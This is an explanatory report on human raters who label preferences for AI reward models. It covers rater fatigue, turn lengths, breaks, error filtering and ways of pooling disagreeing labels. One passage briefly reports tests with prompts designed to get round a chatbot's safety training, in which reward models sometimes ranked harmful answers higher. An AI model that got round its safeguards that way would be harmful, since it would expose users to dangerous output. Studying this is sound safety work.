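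They also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. Suppose reversed and correct labels are equally common. Even if the developer knows the true score of every answer, the best possible test for a reversed label is wrong 25% of the time when the two scores differ by 1.10, and 50% of the time when they are tied. With a gap of 1.10, a quarter of careful raters would choose the lower-scoring answer, so a label favouring that answer could be a slip or a sincere minority view.

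Estimates of how many labels are wrong therefore need some caution. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic error-finding tool flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF as potentially wrong, but many of those could be honest choices between similar answers.

Shared bias is a bigger problem for these filters, because they check labels using a model trained on the same labels. If most raters favour long answers, the model will score long answers higher, and the filter may flag a careful rater's choice of a better short answer as a mistake. The guarantees Luo and colleagues prove also assume that the initial model points in the right direction.

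Asking raters to check their own work may not help much either. Wu had 50 people compare 20 pairs of answers each, and on four pairs showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, then asked them to explain the choice. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this after only 20 pairs, and tired raters would hardly be better at noticing a mistake.

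Filtering people instead of labels can change the results substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

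The 18.6% figure doesn't measure fatigue. As with the PRISM ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues didn't check whether people became less consistent as they worked. Some of the inconsistency may not reflect mistakes either. They measured it by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully distinguished serious privacy threats from trivial ones could look inconsistent.

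Ghafouri and colleagues take the 13-point difference as a sign that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, since random errors should leave both groups with the same average. But random errors can shift the average on a scale with fixed ends. If most prompts deserve a score near 90, raters have more room to err downwards, and someone who answers at random will average about 50. The difference could also mean that the two groups have different standards, in which case filtering changes whose opinion counts. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is still unclear whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

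### Why one mistake matters more in interactive evolution

A single reversed label among HH-RLHF's 160,800 has almost no effect on the reward model, and other raters' labels on similar pairs will tend to correct it. In interactive evolution, only the designs the user picks have offspring, so if a tired user overlooks the only promising design on the screen, it can be lost before anyone else sees it.

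Mistakes also add up differently in interactive evolution, where a user who picks the wrong parent 10% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten generations without an error. The same error rate in preference labels would leave the order of the scores unchanged. Many wrong picks are harmless because the chosen image resembles the right one, and in the simulations with inconsistent users, a varied screen made it easier to recover. But collecting more picks later can't restore a design that the program has discarded.

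One safeguard is to make the search depend less on the user. *Evolutionary Algorithm for Drug Discovery Interim Design Report* (2014) cites earlier work showing that users often make mistakes or lose concentration. In its system, the computer therefore scores candidates alongside the user. Picbreeder's archive of published images is another safeguard.

Reward-model training can lose options in a similar way, but more slowly. If raters share a bias that teaches the reward model to undervalue short answers, the language model will write fewer of them. In the next round, raters will see fewer pairs in which a good short answer could win, so even well-rested people will have less chance to correct the bias.

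## Would rotating raters or shortening their turns improve the labels?

Shorter turns would probably help raters who now work for hours without a break, but no one seems to have published a trial with people who compare AI outputs. The nearest evidence comes from people who score spoken English, inspect luggage or do small online jobs. Combining labels from more people is unlikely to reduce fatigue, because developers already combine many people's labels and some of those people still work very long days.

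### How developers divide up the work

The number of raters varies widely between preference datasets. A small group of PhD students labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The median rater for Community Alignment completed only 26 conversations, but some completed many more, and a few people can produce most of a dataset. For example, if 90 raters completed 26 conversations each and another ten completed 500 each, the median would still be 26, but the ten would have supplied 68% of the conversations.

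*ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters labelled 10,461 pairs of answers. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowd workers, so the average rater made about 184. The experiments trained on only one of the four labels, picked at random, to imitate typical practice, in which many people contribute to a dataset but only one judges each pair. In much of the data for *HPSv3* (2025), a project on AI-generated images, by contrast, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

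AI companies publish less about their own raters. Anthropic has not said how much preference data it used for the models that followed its 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). Kaufmann and colleagues found that research studies generally used fewer than 20 labellers, and thought that commercial systems such as ChatGPT had probably used many more.

Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 科技迷M (2026) in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models.

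Companies rarely publish how long raters work at a stretch, so most of the information comes from the workers. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a job that involved matching images, reviewing AI outputs and writing prompts. Each task had a timer, and the software gave the task to someone else if the worker ran over. Like rotation, this replaces workers, but for being slow rather than tired. Salomons, who used to check work two or three times in an earlier career, had to rush.

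Another worker, whom 科技迷M calls Katya, lost her first Mercor project when it stopped after two days. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. She accepted and judged chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. It makes sense to work as much as possible on a project that could end suddenly.

Some people do this work on top of a full-time job, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), so they may be tired before they start. US data workers describe problems including time pressure, unpaid training and loss of access to work in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

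We can't tell from these accounts how long the average rater works, but they show why a time limit on one project might achieve little, since a rater who reaches it can continue on another platform. Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that some of OpenAI's trainers cheated with AI. There is no evidence that they did so because of fatigue, but such labels could hide fatigue, because a chatbot's choices would be as consistent in the evening as in the morning.

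When one person quits in interactive evolution, another has to take over or the search stops. Preference labelling doesn't need this kind of rotation, because a rater can leave 40 pairs unfinished and return to them the next day, or a colleague can label them at the same time. Developers who want to reduce fatigue can therefore shorten turns, add breaks or choose more carefully who gets which pair, without arranging a handover.

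### Two-hour turns for scoring spoken English

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four work schedules for 72 people scoring the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The schedules differed in hours per day and in how long people scored without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers, of which 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly.

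Raters with shorter days or shorter turns were, on average, more accurate, more consistent and more productive. Accuracy and consistency were highest with a six-hour day split into three two-hour turns. Accuracy was high overall, so there may have been little room for improvement.

This is probably the most relevant trial for preference labelling, because the scorers made skilled judgements of language. But they rated one answer at a time on a fixed scale, while preference raters compare two answers that may both be long. Developers would also struggle to find correct labels for most preference pairs. They could include pairs with an obvious winner, but fatigue may show up mainly on the close ones.

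Shorter turns don't necessarily reduce a rater's daily hours. A developer could replace one six-hour turn with three two-hour turns and still have each person label for six hours. If most of the fatigue builds up over the whole day, raters would also need to work fewer hours in total, which means hiring more people or waiting longer for the data.

### Twenty-minute turns at airport security

European airports rotate security officers on a fixed schedule. After 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images of luggage, officers must take a ten-minute break or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, explain that the limit, which isn't based on research on X-ray screening, was probably inspired by laboratory tests of vigilance. In these tests, people watch for a rare, simple signal and often start to miss it more after about 15 minutes.

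Buser and colleagues tested longer turns at an airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to turns of about 20 minutes or of up to an hour, and analysed results from 41 screeners, who inspected more than 436,000 images. The X-ray system measured accuracy by occasionally adding a picture of a prohibited item to the image of a real bag and recording whether the screener spotted it.

Screeners found 85.5% of these items with the longer limit and 85.7% with the shorter one. However, turns under the longer limit averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and other duties often interrupted them. The trial was also fairly small, and individuals varied enough that the true difference between the groups could be around four percentage points in either direction.

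Within the longer turns, accuracy held steady at a low or average pace but fell over time when screeners had to inspect many images a minute. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a similar pattern in turns of up to 30 minutes. At more than 5.4 images a minute, screeners' detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but it stayed the same at a slower pace.

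Screeners also got faster as they went on, and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues think that people under pressure save effort by searching less thoroughly. Similarly, a rater checking two long answers for a factual mistake might start skimming, and could still choose an answer but would miss more mistakes. Timers like the ones Salomons describes might make this worse, in which case relaxing them could help more than adding breaks.

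A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), found that accuracy fell slightly even within turns of about 20 minutes, and that the decline was again steeper when the workload was high. The study covered 642,035 test images from 1,482 screeners over two years.

The effect of time on task was also tiny. The estimates imply that a typical screener at the checkpoint found about 87% of the test items, and that this rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time on task. A screener one standard deviation below average in skill would find only about 80%. Moving from the noisy checkpoint to a quiet room raised detection by 1.14 points. For this airport, better selection and training would probably improve detection more than shorter turns would, and Latscha and colleagues also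 recommend selection and training over the quiet room.

Airport screening is too different from preference labelling to show how long a rater's turn should be. Screeners spend about four seconds on each image, look for rare objects and find out at once whether they missed a test item. At the pace of the students who compared AI-written stories, a 20-minute turn would end after between three and eleven pairs, and raters would hardly have time to get used to the task.

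The results suggest giving people some control over their breaks. In a simulation that Buser and colleagues cite, beginners inspected luggage images for an hour with ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. Performance was similar under all three arrangements. In the airport trial, screeners said that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, but considered 32 minutes ideal. People may therefore be able to stop before their accuracy falls much, as long as they don't lose money or access to work by stopping.

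### Comics, games and stories for crowd workers

A break can be short. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of small tasks and interrupted some workers with a comic or a gambling game. They used three kinds of task and assigned 30 workers to each combination of task and break, including groups without breaks. They adjusted the payments so that breaks did not affect pay.

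Workers rating Wikipedia articles, a job that involved reading and judgement, did significantly more tasks when given breaks with either a comic or a game. Those who decided whether two database entries referred to the same thing did more with the comic but not with the game. When the work was answering quick yes-or-no questions about images, the game made people quit. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of these tasks.

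*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) tested two diversions, a dice game and a story told in instalments, which appeared about every ten minutes and which workers could skip. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, both diversions kept about 20% more people rating Wikipedia articles, but neither affected accuracy.

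These studies measured how long people stayed, which matters if fatigue makes people leave. Rating Wikipedia articles is more like comparing AI answers than the image task is, so similar diversions might well keep preference raters working. But if a funny story persuades a tired rater to do another hour, the labels from that hour could be worse than those from someone who has just started. Developers would need to check that the extra labels are good enough to keep.

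### Sending each pair to the freshest rater

Developers could also use software to decide who should label each pair. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, tested a system that takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account. All the annotators were simulated, and the labels were for ordinary classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting wine quality.

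For each item, the system chose one of 30 simulated annotators. One version based the choice on past accuracy alone, another on accuracy and mood, and a third on accuracy, mood and fatigue. The annotators became less accurate after 50 labels and again after every 20 more, counting labels from the current and previous work periods. Each drop was two percentage points in one set of tests and four in another.

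With two-point steps, the system that used all the information got 36.78% more correct labels than the one that used only past accuracy. It got 15.93% more than the version that already used mood, so fatigue accounted for a good part of the gain. The accuracy of the models trained on the labels improved by only 2.49% over the past-accuracy version. On an easy breast cancer detection dataset, where the model was already more than 95% accurate, the extra information made almost no difference.

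Much of this result follows from how the simulation works. Mortágua found no data on how quickly annotators tire, so the fatigue steps are guesses. The selection system also used the same steps to predict accuracy, and no real system would have such a good estimate. Mortágua describes the result as expected for this reason.

The comparison also makes the alternative look worse than it needs to, because a system that considers only past accuracy tends to keep choosing the same few people. If one annotator made all 408 labels in two work periods, they would go through 18 fatigue steps and lose 36 percentage points of accuracy. If the nine most accurate people took turns instead, each would make about 45 labels and never reach the first fatigue step. This simple rotation might do nearly as well as the full system without measuring anyone's mood, but Mortágua didn't test it.

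A developer could count each rater's recent labels and stop sending pairs to anyone who had reached a limit. The count would miss fatigue from work on other platforms or a bad night's sleep. Asking raters how tired they are might help, but they would have a reason to say they were fine if an honest answer meant less paid work.

### How short is too short?

Shorter turns also have a drawback if raters need time to settle in. At the start of each turn, a rater may have to remember the instructions and work out again how to weigh accuracy against tone or length. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the best length for a turn.

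Suppose a fresh rater mislabels 5% of pairs, and fatigue raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points with each label. The rate is also ten percentage points higher during the first 20 labels of every turn, while the rater settles in. A break removes all the fatigue, but the rater then has to settle in again.

For a turn of n labels, where n is at least 20, the average error rate is approximately

average error (%) = 5 + 0.05n + 200/n.

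The middle term is the average effect of fatigue, which is half its effect at the end of the turn. The last term is the extra error from settling in, 20 labels times ten points, averaged over all the labels in the turn.

The average error is 16% with turns of 200 labels, 12% with turns of 100, and about 11.3%, its minimum, with turns of 63. It rises back to 16% with turns of 20, because the rater spends the entire turn settling in. Any length between 40 and 100 keeps the error at or below 12%, so there is no need to find the exact optimum.

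The best turn length is the square root of 2 × 200 / 0.1, or about 63 labels, where 200 is the total extra error from settling in and 0.1 is the increase in error per label. If raters tire ten times more slowly, so that error rises by 0.01 points per label, the best turn is 200 labels long, with an average error of 7%. Cutting turns to 63 labels would then raise the average error to about 8.5%. Shortening turns without knowing how quickly raters tire could therefore make the labels worse.

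Breaks may not remove all the fatigue either. Suppose raters work in turns of 100 labels, and each break removes only half of their fatigue. If the first turn has an average error rate of 12%, the second might start five points higher than the first did and average 17%. The third would be worse. A daily limit on labels might then matter as much as the length of each turn.

The slowest of the students who compared stories took almost four times as long per pair as the fastest. In a two-hour turn, the length that worked well for TOEFL scorers, a student would have compared between 17 and 67 pairs. A limit in minutes would therefore be fairer to slow, careful readers, though a limit in labels may make more sense for short answers.

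### What would shorter turns cost?

In the same example, suppose each label takes a minute, every turn ends with a ten-minute paid break, and raters earn $50 an hour. That wage was the median of 3,262 advertised rates on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) on 5 December. Raters may earn more or less than advertised, but the comparison between turn lengths would be the same at any wage.

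Mistakes increase the number of labels a developer needs, as the formula for random reversals showed. The last column gives how much the developer must pay raters, including for breaks, to get as much information about a close pair as one error-free label would provide.

| Labels per turn | Average error | Labels needed to match one error-free label | Pay for those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 2.16 | $2.70 |
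| 63 | 11.3% | 1.67 | $1.61 |
| 100 | 12% | 1.73 | $1.59 |
| 200 | 16% | 2.16 | $1.89 |

Turns of 63 labels produce the fewest mistakes, but turns of 100 are slightly cheaper because the developer pays for fewer breaks. Both cost about 15% less than turns of 200. These savings apply only to random mistakes, and preventing a shared bias could be worth more than the table shows.

Unpaid breaks would shift the cost of breaks to raters, giving them a reason to skip the breaks or work elsewhere. Paying more may not help either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which higher wages led people to label more but not better, and others in which performance bonuses failed to improve the labels.

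Hiring more people adds training costs. If each new rater needs two hours of training, paid at $50 an hour, increasing the workforce from 100 to 200 adds $10,000. For a dataset of 100,000 one-minute labels, that is about 12% of the $83,000 paid for labelling. Letting the original 100 raters take more breaks avoids this expense, though the project may take longer.

Brief training can be useful. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained people scored recordings of spoken English, and their backgrounds and attitudes accounted for about 20% of the variation in their scores. A short online course greatly reduced this influence among a group of unusually harsh and lenient raters, at least in the short run. People who label only occasionally might need to repeat such a course, which would make it more expensive to divide the work among many people.

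Developers could measure how long new raters take to settle in. Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, had 20 experienced English teachers score recordings before training and then in three sessions afterwards, with 100 recordings per session. A similar test with preference pairs could show whether newcomers need 20 labels to settle in or several hundred. Bringing the same people back after breaks of different lengths could also show how much they have to relearn each time.

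The money for extra breaks might do more good if it were spent on helping raters judge the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same people labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, and the reward model's score improved by 1.1 points. For the third, they had search engines and advanced language models to help them check the answers, and the score improved by 3.2 points.

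That experiment didn't measure fatigue, and looking things up could make labelling slower and more tiring. But a rater who can check a fact quickly doesn't have to struggle over it, so better tools might reduce fatigue as well. Developers could test this by measuring whether label quality declines less over a day when raters use these tools.

Rotating raters or shortening their turns could also cause delays. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an early experiment in which one labeller's departure from the usual schedule disrupted training, because the AI system was learning while people were still labelling. Most developers collect labels in batches, so an occasional late rater shouldn't matter much. If they start sending raters new comparisons throughout the day, they may need someone on standby for every break.

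Replacing a tired expert doesn't always improve the labels, even if the new rater agrees on what makes a good answer, and new raters can also have different tastes. In the invented example, an expert who continues past the first 100 labels gets about 20% of the next 100 wrong. A fresh replacement whose error rate starts at 10% instead of 5% would average 17%, so switching improves the labels. If the replacement's rate starts at 15%, the average is 22%, and keeping the tired expert would give better labels.

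## What happens when the people taking turns disagree?

If people who take turns steering a search want different things, the result depends on who had the last turn. Pooling everyone's labels before training largely removes this problem, but the reward model then can't account for how much each person cared, or whether a dissenting label was a mistake.

### Two users with different targets

Suppose two people are evolving a picture and disagree only about its brightness. One wants a value of 0 and the other wants 10. They take turns, and each moves the brightness halfway to their own target. Starting from 5, the first user lowers it to 2.5, the second raises it to 6.25, and the first lowers it to about 3.1. After a few more turns, the brightness alternates between about 3.3 and 6.7. Neither user gets what they want, and the final picture depends on when they stop.

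Longer turns make the swings wider. If each user has four generations in a row, and each generation covers half the remaining distance, the brightness swings between about 0.6 and 9.4. If a whole turn covers only a tenth of the distance, the range is 4.7 to 5.3. People who disagree therefore have a reason to keep turns short even if nobody is tired.

Now suppose that both users rate a set of pictures in advance, and a program then looks for the best average rating. If ratings fall with the square of the distance from each user's target, the best value is 5, whoever rated first. Order matters when users alternate, because each one starts from the picture the other left. Reward-model training minimises an average penalty over all the labels, which doesn't depend on their order. Training programs process the labels in sequence, but they normally shuffle them first.

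Preference labels also give a fixed result, though it may be a poor compromise. Suppose one user wants 0 and the other wants 10, so that between any two values in that range the first picks the lower and the second picks the higher. If each supplies half of the labels, every comparison is a tie, and the labels give the reward model no basis for scoring 5 above either extreme. If the user who wants 0 supplies 60% of the labels, the lower value wins every comparison and the model scores 0 highest. Averaging the users' ratings with the same weights would favour 4. A schedule that gives more turns to whoever tires slowest would also give that person more influence.

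Order matters again when developers run several rounds of labelling and retraining. Suppose two groups of raters with targets of 0 and 10 label alternate batches, and each round of training moves the language model halfway to its current target. If the developer uses only the newest batch, the model swings between 3.3 and 6.7, as the picture did. If the developer keeps the old batches and trains towards the average of all the targets so far, the successive averages are 0, 5, 3.3, 5, 4 and 5, so the swings shrink. Having both groups label part of every batch avoids the swings.

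### Averages, votes and favourites

Averaging ratings favours images that raters feel lukewarm about over their favourites, as Lehman and Miikkulainen found with their paid workers. Many of the interesting images got high ratings from some workers and low ratings from others.

For example, five people might give image X scores of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, and all give image Y a 3. Y has the higher average, 3 to 2.6, and would also beat X in a vote, three to two. But on a screen of nine images, the three people who dislike X may each have a different favourite among the other seven. X is then the favourite of two people and Y is nobody's favourite, so X has the most offspring and Y has none. This is a reasonable risk in a search, because the other three favourites have offspring too.

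If X and Y are chatbot answers and all five people label the pair, 60% of the labels favour Y and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41. The labels don't record how strongly the minority liked X. If X's three low scores rose from 1 to 2, its average would be higher than Y's, 3.2 to 3, but every label would stay the same.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't record how raters would split. Measuring the split would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an even split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels for a single pair.

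Averaging works better for some purposes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models to be less toxic, combining the ratings in five ways.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
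| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last method probably did badly in part because it had so little data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the responses. A lack of data doesn't explain why averaging beat majority voting, because both produce one rating per response. A more likely reason is that one person's strong objection lowers an average but can't change a two-to-one vote. This effect is useful when the aim is to avoid offensive answers, but in picture breeding it lets the people who dislike an unusual image cancel out those who love it.

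### How often do preference raters agree?

Researchers have measured agreement on very different tasks. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished work from their own occupations, and the average comparison took them over an hour. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on pairs of AI answers to 300 prompts, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) reports it on AI-written research reports. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters chose among four labels for each comparison. In *MKA* (2026), raters decided whether an AI system's work on professional tasks passed or failed specific criteria.

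Two studies look at ordinary chatbot answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, with two people per pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowd workers labelled every pair.

| Source | What people judged | How often two people agreed |
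|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Specific pass/fail criteria | 99.8% |
| *TaP* | AI answers | Nearly 80% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% |
| *DeepResearch RewardBench* | Research reports | 63%, or about 85% after discussion |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot answers, with a "no preference" option | 59% |
| *SocialArena* | AI responses, with four possible labels | 57% |
| Jha | Chatbot answers, experts only, with ties | 50% |

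The figure for *SocialArena* is calculated from its report that all three raters agreed on 39% of comparisons and exactly two agreed on 53%. This agreement is better than it looks because the raters had four labels to choose from. Two people choosing at random among four labels would agree only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two labels.

Ties also account for some of the disagreement in MultiPref. *ResponseRank* reports that they make up 26% of the labels. Jha looked separately at 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, but the two groups chose opposite winners on only 9.2%.

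These differences nearly disappear when the labels are averaged. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref using the experts' labels and then the crowd workers', and got the same order both times. Jha suspects a reward model is more sensitive to who does the labelling, because it learns from individual pairs, but did not test this.

The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* suggests that how often raters agree depends largely on what they are asked. Two people might agree about whether a report includes last year's sales figures and still disagree about which of two reports they would rather read. Narrower questions may therefore make it easier to replace one rater with another, though they can't capture everything that makes an answer good.

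### Pooled labels as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on many people's labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of winning when compared with the other possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all the pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score.

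Suppose three raters rank three answers Y, X, Z, from best to worst, and two raters rank them X, Z, Y.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% against Y, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Y | 60% against X, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Z | 0% against X, 40% against Y | 20% |

The reward model scores X highest, although most raters prefer Y to either of the others. If the developer had left out Z, Y would have scored highest. The outcome of a disagreement can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

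Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like Y best pretended to like X least, X would win only 40% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, and Y would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. It is probably stronger for people whose feedback shapes a chatbot they use than for paid raters.

A Borda count depends on how often an answer wins, so it can give too little weight to a large benefit to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Say the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 and the other 20% better off by 10. Including it brings an average benefit of 1.2 per user, but 80%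 of the labels favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer with it 1.39 lower. No method that uses only people's choices can always recover the average benefit, because the choices don't record how much each person gains or loses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same ranking as the average benefit if the variation between people follows the same pattern for every answer and meets some mild mathematical conditions. Ordinary random slips may come close to meeting these conditions, but the grant example does not, because low-income students differ from the rest on one particular subject.

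Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but is not available to the reward model "hidden context". Their examples include the rater's identity and the date. The number of hours a rater has been working would also count, so a tired rater is in effect another voter with slightly different preferences.

They also proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and tested it on Anthropic's data. Some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, but the model wasn't given the task behind each label. When it was trained on either kind of label alone, the text of the answers explained 89% or 77% of the estimated variation in scores. This fell to 53% when it was trained on both, a sign that a hidden factor was affecting the labels.

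The range also helps when caution is needed. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher in 25% of tests with prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. One version of the new model did so in 13% of tests using the bottom of each answer's range, but in 32% using its usual scores, so the improvement came from treating disputed answers as risky. This approach makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would also penalise poems that divide readers.

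### Reward models that keep track of raters

If a dataset identifies its raters, a reward model can learn each rater's tastes separately. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer several scores and each person a set of weights for combining them. Suppose answer A has scores of 3 and 1, and answer B has scores of 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A, by 2.6 to 1.2, while someone with the opposite weights prefers B, by 1.8 to 1.4. The scores might correspond to qualities such as detail or warmth, but the program learns them from the labels and doesn't name them.

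Since everyone shares the same underlying scores, a newcomer only needs to give enough labels to set their own weights. In a test with 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, this method predicted 66.5% of choices correctly, against 63.7% for a single pooled model. On the PRISM conversations, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.0%. That gain is surprisingly large for an average of fewer than four labels per person, and some of it may come from the model being more flexible rather than from learning individual tastes.

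*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences. Training a separate reward model for each person worked well when there was enough data, and methods that shared information between people improved on it by up to 6%. But learning individual preferences reduced performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. A developer might therefore want to keep some standards the same for everyone.

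Dong and colleagues also point out that predictions can't be more reliable than the people they describe. They couldn't measure this limit for the Reddit summaries because those lack repeated labels.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead uses rater identity to estimate how reliable each rater in MultiPref is, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. One language model trained this way won 44.4% of comparisons on a standard test of chatbot answers, up from 39.3% with ordinary training. As with the filters for bad labels, a sincere minority view could look like carelessness.

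Several papers from 2026 try other ways of representing disagreement:

- *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a reward model for each rater, then uses these models as potential members of a jury.
- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who chose each answer, so a three-to-two split stays a three-to-two split.
- Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, look for the main ways in which preferences vary without knowing who made each label. They have tested this on simulated control tasks, not chatbots.
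- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reward model personal information about the user. It predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models.

Most reward models still have trouble with individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the two answers in each pair are equally good in general, but only one suits the user. Leading models struggled to pick it.

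### Fatigue or a different rater?

Rotation makes fatigue harder to measure because the rater and the level of tiredness change at the same time. The invented figures below show how often two raters choose the longer answer.

| Rater | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 40% | 45% |
| Prefers long answers | 60% | 65% |

Fatigue raises both raters' share of long answers by five percentage points. If the second rater works until tired and the first takes over, the share falls from 65% to 40%. Only 5 of those 25 points come from fatigue and the other 20 from a difference in taste, so rotation seems to remove a much larger fatigue effect than it does. If they work in the opposite order, the share rises from 45% to 60%, and a fresh rater seems to have made the bias worse.

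Rater identifiers let the developer compare each person's early labels with their own late ones, which gives the correct five points if the early and late pairs are similar. To measure the difference in taste, both raters need to label some of the same pairs while the raters are fresh. Otherwise, the second rater might choose more long answers because they received more pairs in which the long answer was better. Alternating who goes first each day also helps, since the same person doesn't always work the later turn.

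Jha notes that PRISM, a well-known public dataset, never has two people rate the same item, and that HelpSteer2, another, doesn't identify its raters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) added overlapping judgements to PRISM by having language models play the part of users, for a total of 50 user preferences per prompt. Simulated labels can help test a method for learning tastes, but they contain no information about how tired people behave.

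Asking a second person to label a tenth of the pairs adds only 10% to the number of labels. Without this overlap, a reward model that learns each person's tastes could also learn their fatigue. If someone always labels in the evening after another job, the model's estimate of their taste will include any shortcuts they take when tired.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which then included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963. A reward model that learns to favour one date may penalise a reasonable answer.

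Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to prompts on locally sensitive topics. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

This figure is weaker evidence of different cultural perspectives than it seems. People accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. The written reasons are better evidence, because some people gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting an answer that didn't win.

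Even when raters have good reasons to disagree, a reward model needs some way to tell their preferences apart. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. Adding a description of what each rater was looking for helped prevent this.

Other disagreements look more like mistakes. Agreement in *DeepResearch RewardBench* rose from 63% to about 85% after the raters talked, perhaps because some of them had missed something in a long report. But people also give way to confident colleagues, so a changed label was not necessarily wrong. *Omni-Reward* removed 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree. This is easier to justify than it would be for general preferences, because its raters had an explicit criterion for every comparison.

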